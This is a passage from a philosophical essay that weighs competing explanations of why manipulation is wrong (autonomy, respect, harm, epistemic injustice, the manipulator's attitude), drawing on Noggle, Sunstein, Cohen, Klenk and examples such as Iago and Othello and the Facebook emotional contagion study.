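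Buss's argument from romance is harder to answer. The simplest reply is that an autonomous person would accept only some kinds of manipulation, and that these are not wrong. Timothy Aylsworth similarly thinks that advertisers may manipulate people's desires if those people accept, or would accept, the process that produced the desires. Cordelia would not have accepted what Johannes was doing, but many people enjoy a flirtation while knowing how it works. Tillman, in *Ethical Seduction*, likewise argues that seduction is neither good nor bad in itself, and that people sometimes want it.

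Anyone who gives this reply can keep the link between autonomy and wrongness, but must concede that manipulation as such doesn't threaten autonomy. The reply also leaves open why Cordelia would object. She might say that Johannes was going to abandon her, or that he was lying about something important. Those are good reasons, but Buss can accept them, since she never denied that some manipulation is wrong. *Sexual liberalism and seduction*, however, appeals partly to autonomy to argue that some seduction is always presumptively wrong, even without force, fraud or taking advantage of anyone's desperation. Patricia Greenspan thinks that autonomy is less central to small-scale personal relationships, though it still sets important limits on them.

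Martin and Strudler try to specify when deception doesn't violate a person's autonomy. In their example, a soldier coming home from Iraq asks a friend to get her husband to the airport without telling him why. The friend invents a story, and the husband is delighted. Martin and Strudler hold that the friend doesn't violate his autonomy, because she acts for his sake, isn't correcting a defect in him, and is pursuing a shared good that depends on the deception. They say the same of Beatrice and Benedick in *Much Ado About Nothing*, whose friends trick them into admitting that they are in love.

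Most people will agree that nobody wrongs the husband. But he drives to the airport because he believes a false story, and his mistake is neither his fault nor the result of a risk he knowingly took. Martin and Strudler's own earlier principle implies that this makes his choice less autonomous. The friend's good motives can show that she respects him, but not that she left his autonomy undamaged.

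### When manipulation fails

On this explanation, manipulation is wrong because it damages the target's autonomy, whereas on the Kantian one it is wrong because it disrespects the target. Damage is an effect, and it can be large or small. Enoch describes someone who waits until after a good dinner to suggest a holiday, knowing that his partner will be more willing to agree. One such dinner does little damage to her autonomy, but a relationship conducted almost entirely in this way would do a great deal. Damage can also be outweighed later, as when manipulation leaves its target more autonomous overall. A Kantian is concerned with how the manipulator treats his partner, which need not depend on whether his plan works.

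Suppose Othello realises that Iago is using hints about Desdemona to manipulate him, and ignores them. His capacity for self-government is intact, he has exercised it well, and he still has the marriage he wanted. But Iago has surely wronged him. Othello could reasonably dismiss Iago and never speak to him again, and the lack of harm would be a poor defence.

Iago hasn't manipulated anyone, but he acted manipulatively, and Othello's complaint is about that. This is why Noggle defined manipulative action in 1996 as an attempt. So rather than exclude the case, a defender of the autonomy view would do better to compare Iago to a poisoner whose victim never drinks the poison. We condemn the poisoner because poison kills people. Similarly, we can condemn Iago's attempt because manipulation damages autonomy, even though his attempt did no damage.

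The comparison is good, but it changes the explanation. Othello now objects to Iago's willingness to take over his decisions, which is a complaint about how Iago regarded him. Enoch notes that philosophers think of autonomy both as part of a good life and as a source of limits on what others may do to us. Iago can overstep such a limit without making Othello's life any less autonomous. According to Burra, Raz also thinks that coercion can insult someone by treating her as though she were not autonomous, even when she loses very little by it. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* describes his account as deeply relational. If manipulation can insult people in the same way, Raz can explain why the failed attempt is wrong, but he does so by appealing to respect.

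The failed attempt therefore counts against the view that manipulation is wrong only because it damages autonomy. It supports Kleingeld's version of the Kantian view more clearly than Renzo's, because Iago acts on the same principle whether or not Othello believes him, but when the plan fails he has only tried to put Othello's reason to work. However, Kleingeld's account doesn't explain why Othello has a much stronger complaint when the plan succeeds. Even leaving Desdemona's death aside, Othello then loses autonomy, because he spends his last days acting on suspicions that Iago chose for him, against the love he valued most.

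## Is manipulation wrong because of its bad results?

Othello has a stronger complaint against Iago if the manipulation succeeds than if it fails, partly because he loses autonomy, but also because he loses his wife, his command and his life. Perhaps manipulation is wrong simply because of the harm it does.

Most of the harm is less dramatic than this, and much of it is financial. Sunstein describes a beach hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" without mentioning resort, cleaning and beach fees that add another $90 before tax. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), he describes how banks responded to a new US Federal Reserve rule. They wanted customers to opt in to costly overdraft programmes, so they urged them not to "lose" their overdraft protection. This wording exploited people's tendency to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. In *Preventing Theft*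 (2025), Sunstein adds that manipulators use "sludge", or deliberate friction, such as making a subscription tedious to cancel. He concludes in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025) that some manipulators are thieves.

Manipulation can also harm people's health, as it might for the ninety-year-old whose doctor steered her away from treatment. Within a relationship, it can lead to subordination and abuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some tactics make the next attempt easier. For example, a woman whose partner has taught her to doubt her memory is less able to notice when he manipulates her again. People who discover that a friend has been manipulating them may stop believing him even when he is sincere. Manipulating a whole electorate may also harm democracy.

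### How much does harm explain?

Almost everyone agrees that harm makes a wrongful manipulation worse. A Kantian can accept this, just as she can accept that breaking a promise is worse when somebody was relying on it. But she will add that the manipulation would have been wrong even without the harm.

Harm may also be part of what makes some manipulation wrong. Suppose a shop assistant tells every customer that the coat he is trying on suits him. This flattery may be innocent when the customer likes the coat and can easily afford it. If she knows that he is about to miss his rent, the same flattery seems wrong, and the harm appears to make the difference.

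The claim that only harm makes manipulation wrong is much stronger than the claim that harm sometimes does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, few if any philosophers defend the stronger claim, because manipulation sometimes benefits its target and people still object to it. The designers of a nudge can't answer the complaint that it is manipulative just by showing that it made people healthier. Failed manipulation is also a problem for the stronger claim. If Iago had tried to manipulate Othello and failed, Othello would have lost nothing but would still have a complaint.

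A defender of this view could reply that more things count as harm. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity* (2016), Sunstein suggests that we might see dignity either as part of welfare or as a wholly independent value. If it is part of welfare, an insult makes someone's life go worse, so a manipulator can harm a person even when she profits from the manipulation. But the defender still has to explain why manipulation is insulting. If it is insulting because it fails to respect her as someone who can reason, the defender has accepted the Kantian explanation and is only calling the disrespect a harm.

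### The Facebook experiment

A famous experiment seems to show that people condemn manipulation even when it does almost no harm. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 of its users saw, without telling them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested whether emotions spread between people who only read each other's posts.

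Facebook's News Feed already showed people only some of their friends' posts. The researchers made it leave out some posts containing positive words for one group of users, and some containing negative words for another. Each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance, depending on the user, of being left out when that user loaded the feed, though it could still be found on the friend's own page. Control groups had a similar proportion of posts left out at random. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

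Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand than their control group, and about 0.4 more negative ones. Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote about 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand and 0.6 more positive ones. Effect size is commonly measured by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread among individuals. These effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. Kramer and colleagues argued that small effects add up. They estimated that even the smallest would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day on Facebook in early 2013.

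The paper caused an uproar. Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, warned in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. In a *Guardian* reader poll, 84 per cent of respondents said they had lost trust in the company. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), who cite the poll in *Unexpected expectations*, read 2,790 comments on 20 news articles to find out what had upset people.

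Some commenters objected to Facebook experimenting on them at all, and compared themselves to lab rats. They rarely considered whether the research might do any good, so they don't seem to have been judging the experiment by its results. Other commenters feared very large harms. One asked what would have happened if a user had been on the edge of suicide, and others thought Facebook could use the technique to control elections. These commenters may have condemned the experiment because they greatly overestimated the harm. They may also have had a point, since a tiny average effect is compatible with a serious effect on a few people, and the researchers counted words rather than asking anyone how they felt. Still others thought the experiment was no big deal.

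So the experiment is weaker evidence against harm-based explanations than it first appears. The lab-rat complaints are the best evidence, but they are about secret experiments, and people might make them about an experiment that manipulated nobody. A defender of the harm explanation could also count the lost trust as a harm. But people presumably lost trust in Facebook because they thought it had treated users badly, in which case the lost trust can't be what made the treatment bad.

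### Two consequentialist verdicts on a harmless manipulation

Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act ultimately depends on how good the results are for everyone. That includes people other than the target of manipulation, so both Othello's misery and Desdemona's death count against Iago. But consequentialists disagree about whether to assess the results of each act or of general rules.

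Suppose Leo wants to see a thriller and his flatmate Maya would rather see a comedy. Leo knows she hates feeling left out, so he hints that all her colleagues loved the thriller, although he has no idea whether they did. She goes with him, enjoys the thriller exactly as much as she would have enjoyed the comedy, and never finds out.

According to act consequentialism, an act is right if no available alternative would have had better results. If an honest request would have got them to the comedy, Leo did nothing wrong, because he had a better evening and Maya's was no worse. On the strictest version, it would have been wrong for him *not* to manipulate her. An act consequentialist who judges acts by their likely results rather than their actual ones could say that Leo took too great a risk with Maya's evening or with their friendship. She could condemn Iago's failed attempt in the same way.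 But if the risk was negligible, she has no objection to what Leo did.

According to rule consequentialism, an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. A rule that let people manipulate each other whenever they thought it harmless would probably have bad results. People are poor judges of what is harmless when they stand to gain, and if everyone followed the rule, nobody could trust a friend's recommendation. On this view, Leo acted wrongly even though the evening was a success. This is closer to what many people would think, but it gives Maya a strange complaint. She could object that Leo broke a rule that benefits people in general, but she is more likely to object to what he did to *her*, and the first objection would apply equally if he had manipulated someone else.

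In a 2015 paper, Sunstein sides with the act consequentialists on this point. He argues from welfarism, the view that what matters is how well people's lives go, and concludes that welfarists should not ban manipulation outright. He treats the norm against it as a rule of thumb that usually works well but sometimes leads to serious errors. A rule consequentialist would say that Leo did wrong, but someone who treats the norm as a rule of thumb would say that he took a risk and it turned out well.

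### Why manipulators usually choose badly for other people

If manipulation is only as bad as its results, a welfarist needs a reason to expect bad results. In his 2025 book, Sunstein argues that manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion all replace people's choices about their own lives with the choices of outsiders, who are likely to lack critical information. He takes the idea from John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who were mainly concerned with coercion. Mill thought that ordinary people know far more about their own circumstances than anyone else can. An outsider who wants to help should therefore tell them what he knows and let them weigh it. If he manipulates them instead, we may suspect that he is acting in his own interest.

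An invented example shows how the argument works. A customer is choosing between two phone contracts, one of which is worth £100 a year more to her. Left alone, she would pick the better one 80 per cent of the time. The salesman earns a commission and doesn't know how she uses her phone, so he favours the better contract only 60 per cent of the time. Assume their judgements are independent, and that he always gets his way if he manipulates her. In 100 such cases, we would expect the following results.

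| | Salesman favours the better contract | Salesman favours the worse contract |
|---|---|---|
| Customer would pick the better contract | 48 | 32 |
| Customer would pick the worse contract | 12 | 8 |

In 56 cases the salesman and the customer would choose the same contract, so he doesn't need to manipulate her. In the other 44, manipulation makes her choice worse 32 times and better only 12 times. Customers lose £20 each on average. The salesman is right 60 per cent of the time overall, but only about 27 per cent of the time when he needs to manipulate someone, because disagreeing with someone who knows more is a sign that he is wrong. This strengthens Sunstein's argument, since a manipulator who relies on his overall record will overestimate how much good his manipulation does.

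The argument fits guilt trips less well. The friend with the boxes may know that the woman would be happier at home, so he isn't relying on a worse judgement about what would be good for her. He makes her Saturday worse for his own benefit, and a welfarist who counts both of them has to ask whether he gains more than she loses. He might, because moving house alone is miserable.

### When the manipulator knows more

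Manipulation can easily do more good than harm. Suppose a patient would pick the better of two treatments 60 per cent of the time and her doctor would pick it 95 per cent of the time. If the doctor manipulates her patients whenever they disagree with her, she changes 41 choices in 100, and 38 of those changes are improvements. In this simple model, manipulation does good on average whenever the manipulator is more likely than the target to be right.

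Sunstein accepts this. He imagines a benign manipulator who cares only about the welfare of his targets, knows everything he needs to know and never makes mistakes, and says that welfarists should celebrate him. The main qualification is that people may realise what he is doing and hate it, which reduces their welfare. If the right treatment is worth £100 to each patient, the doctor's patients gain £35 on average, but resentment that cost each of them £40 would outweigh the gain. But people can resent only what they find out about, so the argument gives a well-informed manipulator a reason to hide what she is doing. Sunstein notes that hidden manipulation is risky because it may be discovered, but most people would think that hiding it made matters worse even if nobody ever found out.

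His better reply is that such manipulators are rare. Someone who knows more than the target and wishes her well can usually just tell her what they know. If a doctor explains the treatments, the patient can combine the doctor's knowledge with her own and may choose better than either would have alone. Manipulation then has an advantage only in special circumstances, such as when there is no time to explain, the target can't understand, or people don't act on the facts. Sunstein thinks frightening pictures on cigarette packets might be such a case if they saved many lives that plain information could not.

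This is sensible advice for doctors and governments, and it explains why a general suspicion of manipulators is reasonable. But it mostly shows that manipulation is usually not worth the risk. On this view, a patient would have no complaint if her doctor had excellent reasons to expect that manipulating her would help, and it did. Many people think that even helpful manipulation gives the person manipulated something to complain about. To explain that complaint, a welfarist has to find something bad in the manipulation besides its results.

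### Noggle's Mistake Account

Manipulation may be bad because it spoils the target's thinking. In *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron (2016) argues that good reflection is open-minded and serves the goals of the person deciding. On his view, manipulation is bad because it aims to prevent such reflection or the choice it would lead to. A car salesman may encourage a customer to think hard about the reasons for buying a car she loves. She is reflecting, but only to support a choice she has already made, so on Baron's view he can still be manipulating her.

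Noggle develops a more general version in his 2025 book. According to his Mistake Account, manipulation is influence that works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty mental state, such as Othello's jealousy. In pressure, it is a weak-willed choice, like that of the parent who gave in and bought the phone. Manipulators cause these mistakes by exploiting either biases or the tendency to choose a lesser good that is immediately available over a greater one. A woman who gives in to a guilt trip gets immediate relief from her friend's disappointment but gives up a free Saturday that she values more.

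Noggle then argues that manipulation is always presumptively immoral, because mistakes are bad and every manipulator leads someone into one. Extreme situations can justify it, and the worst cases also damage the target's well-being and autonomy. Unlike the welfarist, he can explain what is wrong with manipulation that doesn't reduce the target's well-being. If the doctor frightens her patient into the right treatment by exaggerating a risk, the patient is better off but has still made a mistake about the risk. Maya likewise made a mistake about her colleagues, even though her evening was just as good.

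Cohen objects that mistakes may have the wrong kind of badness to explain why manipulation is wrong. A mistake is a failure by the standards of good thinking, such as adding up a bill incorrectly, and it need not be morally bad. Chess players set traps to make their opponents blunder, and people don't generally think they should be ashamed of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a related worry, that people often experience manipulation as a violation, and being led into a mistake isn't obviously one.

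As a first answer, Noggle can reasonably say that chess players have agreed to a game in which each tries to induce mistakes in the other, which could remove the presumption against doing so. And something bad but not morally bad, such as toothache, can still be wrong to inflict.

But Noggle's comparison with pain explains only part of what is wrong with manipulation. Suppose a tourist asks two strangers the way to the station. One carelessly sends her in the wrong direction, and the other does it on purpose so that she will walk past his brother's shop. She makes the same mistake and loses the same half hour each time, but she has much more reason to resent the second stranger. Noggle can say that only the second stranger manipulated her, because only his plan depended on her mistake. But the badness of the mistake can't explain the extra resentment, since it is the same in both cases.

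To explain what is wrong with harmless manipulation, Noggle needs mistakes to be bad in themselves for the person who makes them, as toothache is for the person who has it. Many mistakes are bad for people only because of what they lead to, and in those cases the Mistake Account seems to explain no more than an appeal to harm does. It is fairly plausible that false beliefs are bad in themselves, since many people would rather not be wrong even about things that make no difference to them. It is harder to believe that a man's mistake is bad in itself when he lets a friend talk him into dessert against his better judgement, enjoys it, and never regrets it.

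## Does manipulation wrong people as believers and knowers?

Maya's mistake about her colleagues did her no harm, but she might still mind that Leo caused it. Perhaps one person can wrong another simply by interfering with what she believes and knows. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls a related wrong "epistemic injustice" ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge and belief). *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting* (Spear, 2019) quotes her definition of it as injustice in which "someone is wronged specifically in her capacity as a knower".

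A manipulator can harm someone as a believer and knower by causing her to believe something false. He can also lead her to a true belief on bad grounds, draw her attention to the wrong facts, or undermine her trust in her own judgement.

### False beliefs and lucky true ones

Iago uses a handkerchief to make Othello falsely believe that Desdemona is unfaithful. Othello treats the handkerchief as evidence, as many people would. Because Iago has arranged the evidence, looking at it more closely only makes Othello more certain of the false belief. Columbus also held a false belief, that he had reached Asia, but he could have corrected it by exploring further.

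Now suppose the manipulator's suggestion happens to be true. Ruth runs a bakery with a partner, Colin, and her brother Sam wants Colin's place. Sam has no idea whether Colin is honest, but he tells Ruth that Colin seems cagey, and he keeps mentioning a man who once cheated their father. Ruth becomes convinced that Colin is stealing from her and ends the partnership. Colin was in fact stealing, so her decision saves her a good deal of money.

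Ruth's belief is true and useful, but she doesn't know that Colin is a thief. If Colin had been honest, Sam would have dropped the same hints and she would have believed the same thing. If Sam had wanted a favour from Colin, Sam would have praised him, and she would have gone on trusting a man who was robbing her. Her belief depended on what Sam wanted, and it was true only by luck. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates similarly remarks that skilful lawyers can make jurors believe whatever the lawyers want, so jurors may reach the right verdict without knowing what happened.

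Ruth's case differs from that of a patient who trusts her doctor and believes whatever the doctor tells her. The doctor's words depend on the blood test. She would have said something different if the result had been different, so the patient's belief follows the truth by way of the doctor. Sam's words depended only on what he wanted, and Klenk builds a general account of manipulation on a similar indifference to reasons. Ruth has a complaint, even though she gained from the manipulation and her belief was true, because she was trying to find out about Colin and Sam made sure she would reach whatever answer suited him.

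Ruth's complaint would be weaker if the manipulator knew the facts and steered her only towards them. Suppose an accountant discovers the theft and uses Sam's hints on Ruth because Ruth finds ledgers boring. Her belief now depends on the facts. She couldn't give anyone a good reason for it, but people who rely on experts are often in that position. Anyone who thinks the accountant wrongs Ruth as much as Sam did needs a different explanation of the wrong.

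### True facts, badly arranged

Cohen (2018) points out in *Manipulation and Deception* that someone can also mislead people by telling them the whole truth and nothing false, if he tells them so much that they can't follow it. A surgeon might hide the one serious risk of an operation in a list of forty trivial ones. The patient may correctly believe every item and still not understand what she is agreeing to, because she hasn't seen which one matters.

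Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't make every use of it innocent. The surgeon could answer that nobody can present information without arranging it somehow. Cohen makes a similar point about a company that sells blue tranquillisers because people associate blue with calm. If it had to warn customers about the colour, it would also have to warn them about the pill's size, the brand name and the leaflet's wording, which would be ridiculous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares unavoidable influence to the bumping on a crowded underground train. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but it would still be wrong for a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, the surgeon has to put the serious risk somewhere, but she chose to make it item 27.

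### Gaslighting

In the 1944 film *Gaslight*, a husband secretly searches the attic at night. His wife hears footsteps and sees the gaslights dim, and he insists she is imagining things. In the original play, as the philosopher Kate Manne recounts, he has murdered the previous resident of the house, so he has good reason to make his wife doubt what she hears.

Abramson (2024), in *On Gaslighting*, argues that a gaslighter aims to make his target both feel and be incapable of reasoning, perceiving or reacting well enough to form appropriate beliefs and emotions. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, Abramson thinks people now use the word too loosely, for example when they apply it to shaming or betrayal. She also rejects talk of "structural gaslighting" by society at large, because she thinks gaslighting is something one person does to another.

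On this account, gaslighting differs from ordinary lying because a liar usually needs his target's judgement to work. Iago's plan depends on Othello drawing conclusions from what he sees, whereas the husband in the film wants his wife to stop drawing them. Someone who discovers a lie can correct her belief, but a woman who no longer trusts her memory might find evidence of the deception, such as her husband's hat in the attic, and wonder whether she put it there herself.

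Philosophers disagree about what kind of wrong gaslighting is. Abramson treats it as a distinctive moral phenomenon, and in a 2014 paper she denied that the wrong is mainly epistemic. Spear replies that the gaslighter does wrong his target as a knower. In *Normative Isolation* (2023), Bagnoli classes gaslighting as domination, by which she means an illegitimate form of power that violates people's equal standing. She thinks gaslighting works by undercutting the target's self-respect.

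The gaslighting husband makes his wife worse at reasoning and less able to tell that he has done so. A Kantian may doubt that this needs a category of its own, since he plainly fails to respect her rational agency. But calling his disrespect severe leaves out this damage. A man who thinks his wife is a fool and never listens to her also disrespects her as a reasoner, and he might do so for forty years without shaking her confidence. Renzo's version of the Kantian view fits gaslighting badly, because the manipulator he describes exploits a capacity that the target keeps throughout.

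So gaslighting is probably best understood as disrespect that does an unusual kind of damage, because its target loses her means of correcting her other mistakes. A defender of the autonomy explanation can argue that it covers gaslighting too, because the patient fundraiser did the same kind of damage to Ana's standing capacity for self-government.

Abramson's account requires the gaslighter to have an aim, but people can do similar damage without one. Her 2014 paper describes a woman who left one field of philosophy as a graduate student after many small incidents. When she told her fellow students that she felt ignored because of her gender, they asked for examples and explained each one away as a misunderstanding or an overreaction. They may not have meant to undermine her. Kirk-Giannini notes that accounts of gaslighting that don't require intention may be easier to apply, since nobody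 has to determine what the speaker intended. But they risk counting too many cases as gaslighting, because anyone who contradicts another person gives her some reason to doubt either him or herself, and sometimes she has misread the situation.

### Does every manipulator deceive?

Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, argues that manipulation and deception only partly overlap, so whatever makes deception wrong may not explain why all manipulation is wrong. In one of his examples, a mother objects to a trivial decision about her daughter's own life by asking how her daughter can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter is manipulated even though she sees exactly what her mother is doing.

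Belohrad, who thinks all manipulation involves deception, would have to call such open influence coercion. Cohen replies that an unfaithful husband could then escape all blame by showing that somebody had seduced him openly.

Cohen also describes a grumpy man whom a passer-by asks whether a street leads to the market. The man knows, but he doesn't want a conversation, so he says he has no idea. This is a lie, but Cohen doubts that it is manipulation, because a manipulator engages with his target's mind and this man is only trying to get rid of someone. Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville disagree, because they hold that deception is covert manipulation.

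Cohen and Krstić also disagree about whether intentionally causing a false belief that nobody has stated or implied counts as deception. A homeowner makes his house smell of fresh pine, and buyers overestimate what it is worth. Cohen classifies this as manipulation without deception. On his view, a deceiver gives false information to someone whose judgement is working normally, whereas the homeowner gives no false information but interferes with how the buyers judge. Iago does both, since he plants false evidence and stirs up a jealousy that makes Othello worse at assessing it. Krstić rejects Cohen's argument and so sees no reason to abandon the traditional analysis, on which intentionally causing a false belief is enough for deception. Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, responds to Cohen by defining deception in terms of evidence.

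One of Cohen's own examples seems to favour Krstić. A woman tells a man a falsehood so implausible that he doesn't take her word for it. But he reasons that she would never risk such an absurd lie, so he believes it, as she planned. Cohen concludes that she hasn't deceived him, because the direct cause of his belief was his own misjudgement of how bold she is, but most people would surely say that she has.

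For Cohen, the distinction matters morally because he thinks deception is pro tanto wrong and manipulation is not. He argues that we have a duty not to communicate falsehoods, which is a negative duty because it only requires us to refrain from something. A duty to ensure that others judge well would be a positive duty to help them, and he thinks positive duties are weaker, if we have them at all. But the buyers would be content if the homeowner refrained from exploiting their sense of smell, and a duty to refrain from that is just as negative as a duty not to lie.

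Buyers may not have much to complain about when a seller makes a house look and smell nice, since people expect sellers to do this. But suppose one buyer overpays because of the scent and another because the seller lied about the roof. Both have a false belief about what their house is worth, so on the epistemic explanation they have the same kind of complaint. If the second buyer's complaint is stronger, this is presumably because the seller also betrayed his trust.

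### Pressure that leaves beliefs alone

The daughter who sees through her mother is a problem for the epistemic explanation as well as for Belohrad. She knows that her decision is trivial and that her mother is playing on her guilt. The parent of a nagging teenager may also have no false beliefs about phones. Emotional blackmail can even leave its target better informed. If Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya unless she does what he wants, she learns something true about him.

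The best reply is that pressure distorts judgement while it lasts. By the fourth evening of nagging, a parent can think of little except the noise and loses sight of the objections that seemed decisive on Monday. People who give in to temptation often persuade themselves first that it won't do any harm. Similarly, the parent may believe that the phone is a good idea until the nagging stops. On this account, the teenager has skewed the parent's attention, much as the surgeon skewed her patient's, and has sometimes also planted a short-lived false belief. The friend with the boxes may do something similar if he makes a favour look like an obligation.

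This probably fits much nagging, and it would explain why people sometimes wonder afterwards why they agreed. But it doesn't fit a parent who calmly buys the phone to get a quiet house. Nor does it fit Carola, who may be right to believe Mark's threat to hurt himself if she doesn't eat his cooking. A defender could insist that the pressure must have clouded her judgement somewhere, but the only evidence would be that Mark manipulated her, and the clouded judgement was supposed to explain why that was wrong.

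The case of James, who argued his cousin Jacques out of believing in God, raises a different difficulty. If the arguments were sound, Jacques knew more afterwards than before.

A more modest defender could claim only that trickery wrongs people as believers and knowers, and explain what is wrong with pressure in some other way. She would have to give up on a single explanation of why manipulation is wrong, but her view would fit what Carola is likely to say. Carola has no complaint about her beliefs, but she may well object that Mark is using her concern for him to get his dinner eaten.

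## Does the wrong lie in the manipulator's attitude?

Carola objects to Mark's willingness to use her concern for him. Several philosophers think that an attitude of roughly this kind makes an influence manipulative. If it also makes the influence wrong, that would solve two problems. Iago and the friend with the boxes use very different methods, but they might share an attitude. And if Othello sees through Iago and loses nothing, he can still object to Iago's attitude towards him.

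### Manipulativeness as a vice

In *Manipulativeness* (2003), the philosopher Marcia Baron asks what is wrong with being a manipulative person. She uses Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. A manipulative person steers other people too much, or in the wrong way, at the wrong time or for the wrong ends. Someone with the opposite vice holds back when he ought to step in, for example by keeping useful advice to himself or letting a drunk guest drive home.

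The opposite vice shows that leaving people alone isn't always a way of respecting them. A host who says nothing as a drunk guest walks to his car deserves little credit for not manipulating him.

But a person can go too far in influencing others without manipulating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of someone who keeps offering rational arguments about a decision that isn't his to make, after being told they are unwelcome. Suppose a man gives his sister one sound argument after another for leaving her job, although she has asked him to stop. He is overbearing, but he doesn't seem to be manipulating her. If she resigns just to get some peace, perhaps he has manipulated her, but then the pressure makes it manipulation, and he was already going too far long before the pressure had that effect. Coercion is also an excess of influence. Baron could answer that manipulative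 people go wrong in *how* they influence others, as well as in how much. That is plausible, but we would then need to know which ways of influencing people are wrong, and why.

This objection counts more against a definition of manipulation based on Baron's paper than against the paper itself, which is about the character trait. Moore (2016), in a review of *Manipulation*, notes that Baron distinguishes the trait from manipulative acts, and so allows that some manipulative acts may be ethical. But an account of the trait can't explain a target's complaint about a single act. As Noggle observes, people who would never steal from or assault anyone often manipulate their friends and families. If a usually considerate man guilt-trips his sister once, she can still complain about it.

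### Manipulating without meaning to

Baron turned to individual acts in a 2014 essay. She argues that people can manipulate someone by aiming to get that person to do what they want and being reckless about how they do it. They don't have to intend to manipulate anyone, or even be aware of their aim. The friend with the boxes, for example, doesn't have to consciously intend to make the woman feel guilty. It is enough that he wants her there on Saturday and doesn't much mind what he has to say to get her to come.

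Harrison contrasts this with Wood's approach, which starts from the effect on the victim's freedom. On Wood's view, there can be manipulation without a manipulator. Baron's view requires a manipulator, which makes it easier to see whom the victim should blame but harder to apply the view to software. Graff (2025) points out in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that in many cases of algorithmic curation we can't identify any manipulative intention or attitude.

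Kate Manne's example of Joan supports Baron's claim about awareness. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention. She doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but in Manne's telling, that seems to be the purpose of the presents. If that is right, Joan is manipulating her relatives without knowing it. Manne goes further and suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

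Someone who thinks that manipulation requires a conscious plan could deny that Joan is manipulative, but this seems hard to maintain if we imagine how she might react. Suppose her relatives thank her warmly, feel no guilt and go on ignoring her. If Joan is hurt and buys something even more expensive next time, we can reasonably conclude that she wanted more than to please them. People often recognise motives in others who would sincerely deny having them.

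Joan doesn't fit Baron's formula as well as she first seems to. Lawyers usually call someone reckless if she knows about a risk and takes it anyway, and negligent if she should have noticed the risk but didn't. Joan hasn't noticed what she is doing, so she is closer to negligent, which affects how much we blame her. Her relatives could fairly say that she ought to know herself better, but that is a much milder criticism than Othello could make of Iago.

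### Klenk's account of careless influence

Michael Klenk drops the requirement that the manipulator want anything bad for the target, or even anything bad for her thinking. In his 2021 paper on careless influence, he defines manipulative action by what the manipulator fails to care about. His account works as follows:

1. The manipulator wants the target to do, think or feel something.
2. He chooses a method of getting her to do so.
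3. The method may or may not reveal to her the reasons she has for doing it, if she has any.
4. He doesn't care whether it does. Typically, he would have chosen the same method even if it hadn't revealed her reasons.
5. He is therefore acting manipulatively.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk explains that a method reveals reasons if it helps the target act on those reasons because she recognises them. Pictures and displays of emotion can do this, just as arguments can, so he doesn't have to condemn a frightening film about texting while driving.

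The fourth step is about the manipulator's method rather than his goal. A father who gets his small daughter into her coat by pretending it is a race may care very much that she has a good reason to wear it. But he didn't choose the race to show her that reason, so on Klenk's account he is manipulating her. Klenk accepts this. He thinks parents often manipulate young children permissibly, and that doing so becomes less acceptable as the children get better at responding to reasons.

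Klenk's account doesn't require manipulation to succeed. He describes a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride by asking her to imagine what her colleagues would think. If manipulation had to be hidden, the salesman wouldn't be manipulating a buyer who saw what he was doing. Klenk finds it odd that whether she notices should determine whether he is manipulating her. His account therefore deals easily with Iago's failed attempt.

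Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. The comparison suits the salesman better than Iago, who cares a great deal whether the handkerchief will help Othello see the truth, because his plan fails if it does. Klenk can still count him as a manipulator, since Iago didn't choose the handkerchief to reveal Othello's reasons to him. But calling Iago careless with Othello's judgement leaves out that he set out to ruin it.

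### The politician who doesn't care

Klenk argues that his account covers cases that the trickery view misses. In one, a politician discovers that voters are worried about the environment. She doesn't care about the environment herself, but she gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. She doesn't seem to be a manipulator on Noggle's 1996 version of the trickery view, because her listeners don't fall short of any ideal when they accept good arguments. Klenk thinks she is still manipulating them, because she uses the arguments only to win.

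A defender of the trickery view can reply that the politician does cause a false belief, since the voters presumably think she means what she says. Klenk anticipates a reply like this. He argues that if the voters' mistake is to let a disingenuous person influence them, then the trickery view defines manipulation as getting people to break a rule against being manipulated, which is circular. But the defender doesn't need that rule, because the voters believe the politician cares about the environment, and that belief is false.

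The case is also a problem for Klenk's own test. Suppose these voters are so discerning that only good arguments will move them. If the politician's arguments had revealed no reasons, they wouldn't have worked, so she wouldn't have used them. She therefore passes the test in the fourth step, although she cares only about winning. Klenk (2024) avoids this problem in *Rethinking Manipulation*, where he now defines influence as manipulative if the purpose of revealing reasons to the target doesn't explain why the influencer chose that means. The politician's purpose was to win, so she counts as a manipulator again.

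### Whose standards count?

If manipulation depends on the influencer's state of mind, a person with strange enough beliefs might never manipulate anyone. Klenk discusses a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike sincerely believes that she *ought* to feel extremely guilty.

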